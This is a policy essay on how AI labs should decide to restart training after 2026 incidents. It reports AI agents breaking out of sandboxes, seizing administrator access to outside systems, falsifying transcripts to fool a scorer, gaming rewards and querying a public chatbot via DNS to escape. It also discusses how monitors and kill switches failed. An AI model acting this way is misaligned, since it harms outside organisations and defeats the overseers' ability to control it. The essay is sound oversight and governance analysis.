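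Alaga and Schuett also suggest setting a higher bar for resuming than for pausing, with more demanding and more varied tests. This makes sense after an incident, because suspicion is enough to justify a short pause, but resuming calls for evidence that the problem is gone. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A rule this simple is much harder to write for restarting, and Alaga and Schuett accept that whoever decides will need some discretion.

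Fixed criteria can also go out of date. OpenAI is rewriting its main safety framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical. A lab could treat its criteria as defaults and require a written reason for any departure. Staff could then adapt to a new kind of incident, but they couldn't quietly drop a requirement because a training run is behind schedule.

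The most practical approach may be to require more evidence for jobs with more access. A lab that cannot estimate p can still list the credentials, networks and shared services available to a job. The lab can restart a training job on new, unconnected machines once staff have checked that it is isolated. If a job runs thousands of agents with their filters off and access to a shared service, the people who want to restart it should have to show that the earlier problem is gone and that a new one would do little damage.

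The list should include whatever the job could reach if one barrier failed. On 7 July, OpenAI's agents officially had access to a package service but not to the internet. By the next day they had reached the internet through flaws in the service that OpenAI had not known about.

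## What labs have required before restarting

After the incidents of July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work, and by the end of August they had restarted much of it. Both published some of the conditions they had set themselves for restarting. The table combines those in OpenAI's announcement of 18 August, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). An RL environment is a training task with its simulated surroundings and grader.

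| Work stopped | Restart | Condition the lab gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research models that could run code or use tools with internet access | In stages | A more restricted way of running code, then a separate review of each workload |
| OpenAI: RL on its latest models meant for deployment | After two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest RL run | 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
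| OpenAI: some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | None published |
| Anthropic: its own hacking evaluations | By 31 August, after a brief pause | Automatic blocking of escape attempts, a search of recent transcripts, stronger isolation |
| Anthropic: partners' hacking evaluations of unreleased models | By 31 August | A list of security practices for partners |
| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | Mostly by 31 August, after several weeks | Automatic blocking adapted to training; some environments still awaited manual review or a better version of it |

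### OpenAI's conditions

OpenAI now requires a stronger sandbox for any workload that runs code written by a model, and for any software that a model's output could compromise. It designed its new network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is no longer enough to reach the internet or other internal networks, as breaking into Artifactory had been in July. The strictest controls apply to Astra, models built for hacking and all other cyber-related work. ExploitGym stayed switched off, and according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI did not automatically clear even lower-risk hacking evaluations to resume.

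The monitoring uses detectors that read the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word. They pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, for any purpose.

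OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something concerning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it covers. A job that needs 1,000 chips to run a model would need about 200 more, though OpenAI says the amount varies a lot between workloads. The 20 percent applies only to monitored work, so monitoring takes a smaller share of the company's total computing power.

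If OpenAI meets both targets, about an hour will pass between detection and a pause. On 19 July, it took five and a half hours from the alert to begin stopping the runs. A pause within an hour would have interrupted the agents' takeover of Hugging Face's clusters. It would have been too late on 26 June, when agents created two administrator accounts within about 20 minutes of gaining administrator rights, and those accounts would still have had to be removed after the pause.

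The rule also changes what staff have to prove. On 27 June, responders traced a port scan to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. If the alert had counted as one of the most serious, the rule would have required staff to show that it was false. They could not have done so, because the scan was real, and the run would have stopped two days before agents first used a plugin to run commands on Artifactory.

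OpenAI also plans to set thresholds for misbehaviour during RL. The worst misbehaviour would lead to immediate containment, while milder problems could be corrected later in the run or before the next one. This is sensible, because a lab that stopped for every instance of cheating would struggle to finish a run. But OpenAI has not published the thresholds, so outsiders can't tell when it would keep training despite a problem.

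### The incident and Astra's hacking ability

OpenAI slowed down because of both the July incident and evidence that Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It confirmed that judgement on 1 September. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) treats the incident and Astra's abilities as separate reasons for its new safeguards.

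The two reasons call for different evidence. After an incident, a lab needs to know that the old footholds are gone and that the model is less inclined to repeat what it did. If the model has a dangerous ability, the lab needs to know that its safeguards work, even if the model has never misbehaved. A list of repaired flaws is also less reassuring when the model can find new ones. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

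OpenAI says it used the two-week pause after the incident to harden its training infrastructure. It held its largest planned run, for a future version of Astra, for longer. On 18 August, it said this run would also wait for smaller runs and evaluations to produce more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later, saying the new safety and security requirements were in place.

OpenAI did not report what the smaller runs had shown. The results may well have been good, and the same announcement included some encouraging test results for Astra. But OpenAI did not link those tests to the decision, so it is unclear whether the run resumed because the evidence was good or because the engineering work was finished.

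### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts suggesting that Claude had reached the internet. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, a pause it did not disclose until the end of August. Anthropic told Axios that it paused training to allow time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

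Before resuming its own evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier to detect suspicious actions by models. When a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved high-risk evaluations into stronger sandboxes and searched recent transcripts. It found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find that staff had made mistakes in setting up sandboxes and that models had used some of them. It was still fixing these mistakes when it announced the restart. Anthropic did not say how often models had tried to break out and failed, which would have been more informative about the models.

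Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training so that RL would not reward the model for getting past it. A model rewarded that way can learn to evade the monitor, so a lab that reused its evaluation safeguards in training without changing them could make its model harder to monitor.

Partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards have to meet further conditions. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access, and the partner should verify this before every evaluation. The partner should have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. During the evaluation, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic and end the evaluation if it goes out of scope.

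Prompts should state limits as instructions ("do not use the internet") rather than as facts ("there is no internet"). In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, its prompts had incorrectly stated that there was no internet.

Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution. ExploitGym might not have passed this check, since no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Some of those tasks may be solvable but extremely hard. A lab could still leave them out of the first evaluations after a restart and lose little, because a task that every model fails doesn't help compare models.

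Anthropic restarted before it had established the full extent of its incidents, or at least before it published the result. It disclosed the fourth incident, from January, only after both kinds of evaluation had resumed. Restarting at that point was probably reasonable for the evaluations, because the new barriers should work regardless of how many earlier runs went wrong. It was less helpful to the organisations affected by the January incident, who needed Anthropic to find it whether or not evaluations were running.

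### Restarts that changed the training

In February, Anthropic noticed odd habits in a model called Mythos Preview during an RL run. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it piled on caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments responsible, and resumed. Staff had noticed the problem within days, so the rollback discarded only three days of training.

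Anthropic had a larger problem in spring, when it was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Every environment that needed fixing had to pass a new review before entering another training run.

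Anthropic found that human reviewers had weakened this condition by sometimes dismissing correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for too long. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could fail in the same way, because staff can avoid a pause by deciding that an alert is false. Both labs could check for this by having someone else review a random sample of dismissed warnings.

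Anthropic also tested how much these flaws matter by training a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. It then put the model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, where the model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. It misbehaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The effect is probably weaker in an ordinary run, which mixes flawed environments with many good ones. Still, this is strong evidence that a lab should fix the tasks before it resumes RL.

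OpenAI followed a similar sequence with a model trained to work for long periods. It found that when the model ran into the limits of its sandbox, it often kept looking for a way around them, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user. According to a passage that thezvi quotes, the company paused access, built new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring.

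### What the evidence for a restart shows

Most of the conditions the labs published in August are about stronger barriers. Evidence that a barrier works shows that a route is closed, but not that the footholds are gone, and a restart needs evidence of both. For example, cutting the sandboxes off from the internet would not have removed Artifactory's stolen signing key. OpenAI also rebuilt the affected systems.

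**Decoy tests** measure whether a model is inclined to misbehave. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards customers get, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests. Astra never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol makes the result for Astra more credible. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July attack, so the test detects the problem in at least one model known to have it. If every model had passed, it might have been because the decoys were unconvincing.

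But Astra was not one of the models that attacked Hugging Face, so its result doesn't show that OpenAI repaired either of the two that did. The result is better evidence about whether future versions of Astra are safe to train. Even that evidence is limited, because the agents that regained administrator access on 19 July ran on a model from the Astra family with different post-training. Astra may also have recognised the decoys as a test.

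OpenAI published the rates but not the number of tests, which is needed to interpret a result of zero. By the 3/n rule for samples with no bad runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent after 100 clean tests, or about 0.3 percent after 1,000. In a restart with 20,000 agents, up to 600 would go after forbidden targets at the higher rate and up to 60 at the lower one.

OpenAI also tested what Astra does when an automatic reviewer rejects one of its actions. The model could stop, look for a safer alternative, retry a similar command or exploit a badly configured setting to get around the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around it. The test is useful evidence because it measures how the model responds to a working safeguard, and the new safeguards will reject many actions.

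**Retrospective tests** check whether new monitoring would have caught an old incident. For example, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate relies on hindsight and doesn't include a false alarm rate. If the monitor had also paged staff about hundreds of harmless runs, they might not have stopped the harmful one.

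Anthropic's published test was more informative because it included a failure. The company's new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, and the safeguards in one of its coding products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. But another set of new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the attack by Mythos 5. AI monitors can miss or misread what a model is doing, and Fortune (2026) suggested that monitoring models' reasoning may not be a particularly effective defence.

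The labs could get better evidence by exchanging transcripts of their incidents. If OpenAI ran its monitors on Anthropic's transcripts before OpenAI's developers had studied them, and Anthropic did the same with OpenAI's, each lab would learn how well its monitors detect an attack they were not designed around.

### The second pause

The August restart lasted less than a month before OpenAI stopped again. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in a training sandbox had to identify the author of a blog post from clues. The sandbox was supposed to keep it off the live internet. Its search tool kept returning unrelated material, so it looked for other ways to get information and found that it could still reach the service that translates website names into network addresses. It used this service to put questions to a public chatbot, as described by Zinner (2026), in *What Would It Take to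 Restart?*

After the chatbot answered a test question, the model sent 18 more. It used 14 to pass on clues about the author and the rest to ask for help getting online or escaping another way.

This was much less harmful than the attack on Hugging Face, but the circumstances were similar. A tool did not work as the task required, the model kept trying, and it found a way out through a supporting service. In August, OpenAI had tried to prevent this kind of escape, but according to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, the improvements it had made since July were not enough.

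TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch also failed. Staff can follow a rule to pause a run within 30 minutes only if they have a reliable way to stop it, so a lab should test its kill switch on live workloads before restarting them at scale.

OpenAI announced on 23 October, about four weeks after the second pause, that it had resumed training its most advanced models, this time with internet access barred, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" for training and evaluation, and a large effort in which the company's strongest models attacked its containment. It reports three kinds of findings: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication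 between tasks that OpenAI meant to isolate.

Testing a system with attacking models gives better evidence than a list of repairs, because the models look for routes that nobody has listed. But the number of flaws they find is hard to interpret by itself, since a high count could mean either that few are left or that many remain.

A lab can roughly estimate the total number of flaws by having two teams search separately and comparing what they find. If one team finds 10 flaws and the other finds 8, the estimated total is 10 × 8 divided by the number that both found. If they have 6 in common, the estimate is about 13 flaws, of which the teams have found 12. If they have only 2 in common, the estimate is 40, of which they have found 16.

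The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are about equally easy to find. Two copies of the same model would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. A lab should therefore use different models or add a human team. These tests also cover only containment, so a lab needs separate evidence about whether the model tries to escape.

### What safety frameworks say about restarting

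The labs' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous models, have mostly dealt with stopping. Anthropic's original promise to pause implied that it could restart once its safety procedures had caught up with its models. PC Gamer reports that the February 2026 version of Anthropic's framework dropped explicit references to pausing, which removed that condition as well.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required the company to halt further development of a model with a Critical ability until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, allowed for pausing development or deployment if a model reached a danger threshold before the protections were ready. These rules also deal with models whose abilities advance faster than their safeguards. They would help a lab decide when to resume work on a model like Astra, but they don't explain how to establish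 that a stolen key no longer works or that a model no longer has an unwanted behavior.

*Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, was an early attempt to apply incident response to frontier models. It describes what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous, from restricting some users or features to withdrawing the model. A lab can also lift these restrictions one at a time as evidence comes in. But the paper is about models in public use, and in 2026 the harder decisions concerned training runs and evaluations that customers never saw.

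On 28 September, during its second pause, OpenAI came closest to a rule for restarting when it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. It would like the documentation to become a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and investigating misalignment incidents.

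A requirement like this would make a lab write down why it thinks a run is safe to continue, including what it knows about earlier incidents. On 7 July, the lab would have had to explain why models that had just broken into Artifactory would not do so again. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from research to public release and has a section on incident response and disclosure.

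## Who approves a restart and who checks

When OpenAI and Anthropic resumed work in 2026, they judged for themselves whether they had met their own conditions. In some other industries, a regulator has to approve a restart after a serious failure.

### Restarts that needed a regulator's approval

In March 2002, while the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was shut down for refuelling, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Under the hole, only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick had held back the reactor's high-pressure water. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) barred the plant from restarting without approval, and in April put it under a special process for shut-down plants with performance problems. A panel of NRC staff decided what the operator, FirstEnergy, had to fix, and checked the work.

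Besides a new lid, the panel's checklist covered the root cause, other safety equipment, the inspection programmes that should have caught the leak, and whether managers had put production ahead of safety. This wider search found unrelated faults, including a risk that debris would clog the emergency cooling system. In autumn 2003, FirstEnergy brought the cooling system to full operating pressure with the reactor still off, and held it there for a week to look for leaks. In December, NRC inspectors found weaknesses in how staff ran the plant, so they returned early the next year. James Caldwell, who headed the NRC's regional office, approved the restart on 8 March 2004, two years after workers found the hole. The NRC also ordered yearly outside assessments for the next five years.

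The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes in five months had killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor had led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing rewrote the software to compare two sensors. The FAA also required test flights, wiring changes, new cockpit procedures and simulator training for pilots. In June 2019, FAA test pilots found a separate problem with the flight computer, which Boeing also had to fix. The head of the FAA, Steve Dickson, flew the aircraft himself in September 2020 and signed the order ending the 20-month grounding on 18 November. Airlines still had to modify each aircraft before it could carry passengers.

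The US Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had a shorter suspension. In July 2019, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped the institute's work with microbes and toxins officially listed as especially dangerous. CDC inspectors had found that staff were not following containment procedures properly and that the system for decontaminating waste water was unreliable. The institute had to correct both problems to the CDC's satisfaction. The CDC allowed limited work in November and lifted the suspension completely in late March 2020, about eight months after it began.

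The CDC acted at Fort Detrick because the barriers had failed, without waiting for harm, and the Army said that nothing dangerous had escaped. A similar rule would have applied to OpenAI on 5 July, when responders found an administrator-level compromise that had so far caused only an outage. A panel like the one at Davis-Besse would probably not have accepted a rebuilt package service as enough for a restart. It would have asked why agents had attacked the service and who had known about it. Some OpenAI staff had known about the message board since May.

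The week at full pressure was good evidence about Davis-Besse, but a week of clean runs is much weaker evidence about a model, because the model may behave better if it suspects a test. A human intruder can also evade a check by moving to a machine that nobody is checking. By contrast, a hole in a steel lid stays where it is while inspectors look for it, and the 737 MAX's software did the same thing on a test flight as it did with passengers on board.

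FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the condition of the reactor lid, and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Inspectors could still check for themselves by examining the steel or flying the aircraft. At an AI lab, both the staff and the model under inspection might mislead an inspector.

The regulators were also much better at controlling the restart than at ordering the stop. The NRC had wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001 but let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that it did so in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost, so an outside approver can be under commercial pressure too. After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the unmodified fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, and the agency let the planes keep flying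 while Boeing worked on a fix.

### Who decides inside a lab

No US regulator has similar power over a lab, so the company makes the decision. In its technical report on the July attack, OpenAI promises to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which its models misbehave. It lists pausing work, isolating systems, notifying other companies and "approving restoration" among the decisions that need a clear owner, but doesn't name one. The promise suggests that it was not clear in July who could approve a restart.

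The report describes two bodies that reviewed the investigation and the repairs. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of OpenAI safety leaders, who assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, then make recommendations to the company's leadership. The Safety and Security Committee provides oversight from outside management. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in 2025, the committee can halt the release of a model, but that power may not apply to the restart on 7 July, which was of an internal test.

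OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. The team had monitored catastrophic risks. Those groups may do the job just as well, but a reorganisation during an incident makes it harder to tell who is responsible for saying no to a restart.

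Even a well-designed internal process leaves a lab with a conflict of interest, because the lab is judging its own restart. In August, OpenAI told Axios that many paused workloads would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard, but OpenAI wrote that standard and decided which workloads met it. A lab can reduce the conflict by giving the decision to a named person who doesn't run the waiting project and whose pay doesn't depend on it, and by having that person sign a written reason, as Caldwell and Dickson in effect did. This takes almost no time or money. It would not have guaranteed a better decision on 7 July, but it would have required someone to ask what other teams knew about the package service.

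OpenAI also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its main findings. A hired firm has useful expertise and can embarrass a client that ignores its advice, but it works for the client and cannot block a restart.

### METR's proposal and what OpenAI allowed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents from several companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to log incidents systematically and outsiders to lead, or at least review in depth, investigations of the worst ones.

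The next day, METR agreed with OpenAI on terms for an investigation of the July attack. The table compares the proposal with what METR was able to do.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Establish which models took part, in what conditions, and how their reasoning developed | Covered, for 26 June to 13 July |
| Look for deception and for cooperation between agents | Covered |
| Find out whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Out of scope |
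| Trace the behaviour to particular training runs | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the developer's planned fixes address the root cause | Out of scope |
| Run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Not possible for the main model |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers, in some depth |
| Search training data for similar behaviour | Not part of the investigation |

Most of the topics METR could not cover matter for a restart. Knowing how the agents cooperated helps a lab design better barriers, but whoever approves a restart has to know whether the cause is gone, and METR was not allowed to assess that. The extent of the compromise and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards were also out of scope.

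The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. OpenAI could still have let a few investigators use a copy on an isolated machine, as METR's proposal would require. METR also suggests retraining a model without certain parts of its training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This is a strong test of what caused the behaviour, but it would be expensive for a frontier model.

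OpenAI set the dates and added one of the seven agreed questions, on whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the behaviour. It first planned for two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. The visits totalled six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

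### The criticism and METR's defence

Several members of Congress objected to how little outsiders had seen. A September letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and allowed data on only a single week. Fortune (2026) also gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period was 18 days, but nearly all the transcripts came from that last week, so the complaint about the single week is fair in substance.

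Senator Josh Hawley opened his own investigation. He called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew its agents had gone rogue, and he objected that the company's report left out important details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI for its logs, but the company referred him to its own reports and METR's instead. In a follow-up letter published by his office, he called the reply "insufficient" because it did not include the logs. A company can therefore also use a voluntary investigation with a narrow scope as a reason to refuse a wider one.

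Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, compared the arrangement to an aircraft manufacturer limiting a crash investigation. Fortune reported the comparison and argued for a regulator that can compel labs to hand over evidence.

In its defence, METR says it depends on good working relationships with the companies. If the first lab to invite investigators in looked bad as a result, the next might refuse to admit them. METR says it was aware of this throughout, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing what to leave out. It stands by its conclusions on the questions it was asked, and praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data than the company had originally planned.

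This is unusually candid, and the main point is right, since the alternative to a limited investigation in July was probably no outside investigation. But the statement is also the best argument against leaving approval to an investigator the lab can decline to invite again. METR was describing events, so it could keep the facts accurate while softening the emphasis. If it had been asked whether OpenAI could restart, the same worry would have affected the answer itself.

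### Anthropic's broader terms

METR got better terms for its investigation of the incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic says the agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and that METR can have as much time as it thinks necessary. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and staff may share confidential information.

The arrangement was useful before METR had read anything. In August, while gathering transcripts to hand over, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that their July search had missed, and it contained the fourth incident. Having to show its records to someone else gives a lab a reason to check that they are complete.

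METR's findings were not on its list of updates as of 23 November, but that list also omitted the investigation at OpenAI, so their absence means little. By then, Anthropic had long since resumed the paused work. If an outside investigation takes months and the pause lasts weeks, the investigators can determine whether the restart was wise only after it has happened.

In October, Anthropic went further and gave a METR team roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about safety is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to review it and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models go wrong and should not hold shares in the company.

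The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). Anthropic cannot block METR's publications. It can require METR to remove information only in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside the largest banks.

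Unlike the regulators that bank inspectors work for, METR cannot order a company to change its behaviour. A company's right to remove information can also matter a lot. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the removals.

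Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was a lighter review published two weeks earlier. It was done under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's own risk report, so there was probably little to remove. Outsiders who see more will usually have to leave more out of what they publish. That is a real loss to the public, but less of a problem for a restart, because the person approving it can read the evidence without publishing it.

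Outsiders can also test a specific safeguard, which takes less time than a full investigation. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misbehaving models and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR published on 22 October. OpenAI had relied on wider monitoring when it restarted RL training in August, and a test like this before the restart would have helped show whether that monitoring was good enough.

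### What the law requires

As of December 2026, none of the main rules for frontier labs requires anyone's approval before a restart.

| Rule | Reporting | Investigation | Approval before restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No outside investigation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No outside investigation | No |
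| EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose AI | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The company analyses the root cause | No |
| White House accord of September 2026 | No legal duty | Companies promise to use outside auditors or evaluators | No |

SB 53's reporting duties are also narrower than they look, because they apply only to "critical safety incidents". Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a spy could copy a lab's best model without creating a duty to report under this law. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The July attack might qualify because agents falsified parts of their transcripts, but lawyers could dispute this because the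 agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer.

A company that follows the EU's code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and must explain the chain of events, the root cause and its response. The European Commission can also restrict a model on the EU market or order its withdrawal. A company has no reason to call this power restart approval, but in practice it would need to satisfy the Commission before selling the model again. However, the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the European reporting rules may not cover it.

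Late reporting was not the main problem in July, since OpenAI disclosed its agents' link to the attack the day after finding it. The failed restart came two weeks earlier, after a compromise inside OpenAI's own systems that had hurt nobody. No outsider knew about that restart, and probably none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell a regulator about the compromise in time for the regulator to object.

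SB 53 gives a large developer one way to make outside approval of restarts legally binding on itself. The law requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it, so if the framework required an outside signature before certain restarts, restarting without one would break the law. However, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is what a lab losing $7 million per week of delay would lose in one day.

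Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had agreed under the voluntary White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by 31 January 2027. Auditors who already work inside a lab and know its systems could review a restart much faster than newcomers, but whether they will have a role in that decision depends on standards that do not exist yet.

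Congress has considered two stronger measures, neither of which has become law. A proposed Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Representative Lieu's office. Another bill would require security audits of the most powerful models by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. If authorities could halt a model, they would also need a rule for when to lift the halt. The people writing that rule would have less information than a lab does now and would face all the same difficulties.

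California's lawsuit against OpenAI could affect restarts more directly, because the state is asking for an injunction as well as penalties. If it wins, a judge could set conditions for OpenAI's hacking tests, and OpenAI would be in contempt of court if it resumed them without meeting those conditions. The case could also force OpenAI to hand over documents showing who decided to restart on 7 July, and why. But the state sued on 16 November, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced the end of its second pause. Courts are too slow to approve individual restarts, and a judge would need technical experts to say whether the conditions made sense.

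### Should an outsider have to approve?

The main argument for outside approval is that other companies bear much of the risk of a bad restart. The lab's judgement can also become biased, even when everyone acts in good faith, because the people who know the system best are often the ones who most want to get back to work.

An outside approver needs expertise, which is scarce. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted in Common Dreams, argue that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the July attack. They propose a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and work with groups such as METR. Until such a body exists, a law requiring outside approval would leave the decision to officials who either cannot judge the evidence or rely on the lab's engineers to judge it. The FAA had this problem with the 737 MAX. It delegated much of the original certification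 to Boeing employees and missed how powerful the new software was.

The approver doesn't have to redo the whole investigation. The NRC left FirstEnergy to replace the reactor lid and find the root cause. It told the company what to demonstrate, inspected the results and required more work when they weren't good enough. A small team could do much of this at a lab by asking for the written argument, choosing a few claims to test and trying to break the new barriers. The team would need the right to choose those claims itself, which METR didn't have at OpenAI.

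A stronger objection is that review takes time. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each week of delay costs a lab $7 million. A stop as long as the 737 MAX's would then cost about $600 million, and the model would be obsolete by the end of it. But a much shorter review can still be worthwhile. If one in five of the lab's proposed restarts would go wrong and cost it $200 million, and an outside reviewer would catch half of those, the review would save $20 million on average, enough to justify a delay of nearly three weeks. If the damage to everyone, including people outside the lab, came to $2 billion, the review would save $200 million and justify a delay of about six months. One in five may be far too high for routine work. At one in a hundred, with a loss of $200 million, the review would justify only about a day's delay.

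Requiring outside approval for every workload makes little sense. Someone at the lab can approve restarting an isolated training job on new machines. But outsiders should approve any restart of thousands of agents with their safeguards off, on a system that such agents have just broken into. At Fort Detrick, the CDC allowed limited work to resume after four months and the rest after eight. An AI lab could also restart in stages, resuming low-risk jobs quickly on its own authority while outsiders examine the few that could hurt other people.

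The hardest objection to requiring an approver is that labs may hide incidents to keep control of the restart. If calling something an incident brings in an approver, staff have a reason to call it an outage. OpenAI's 5 July compromise first came to light as an outage. METR's worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators is a version of the same problem. It arose even though METR had no power to stop anything.

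Aviation encourages reporting partly by protecting people who report. Since the 1970s, pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar rule for labs could protect a company that reports promptly. In one respect it would work better for a lab than for a single pilot, because many people at a lab see the same alerts and any of them could report. SB 53 already protects some employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks. That protection would have to extend to less dramatic warnings, such as a report that a server was rebuilt and a test resumed the next day.

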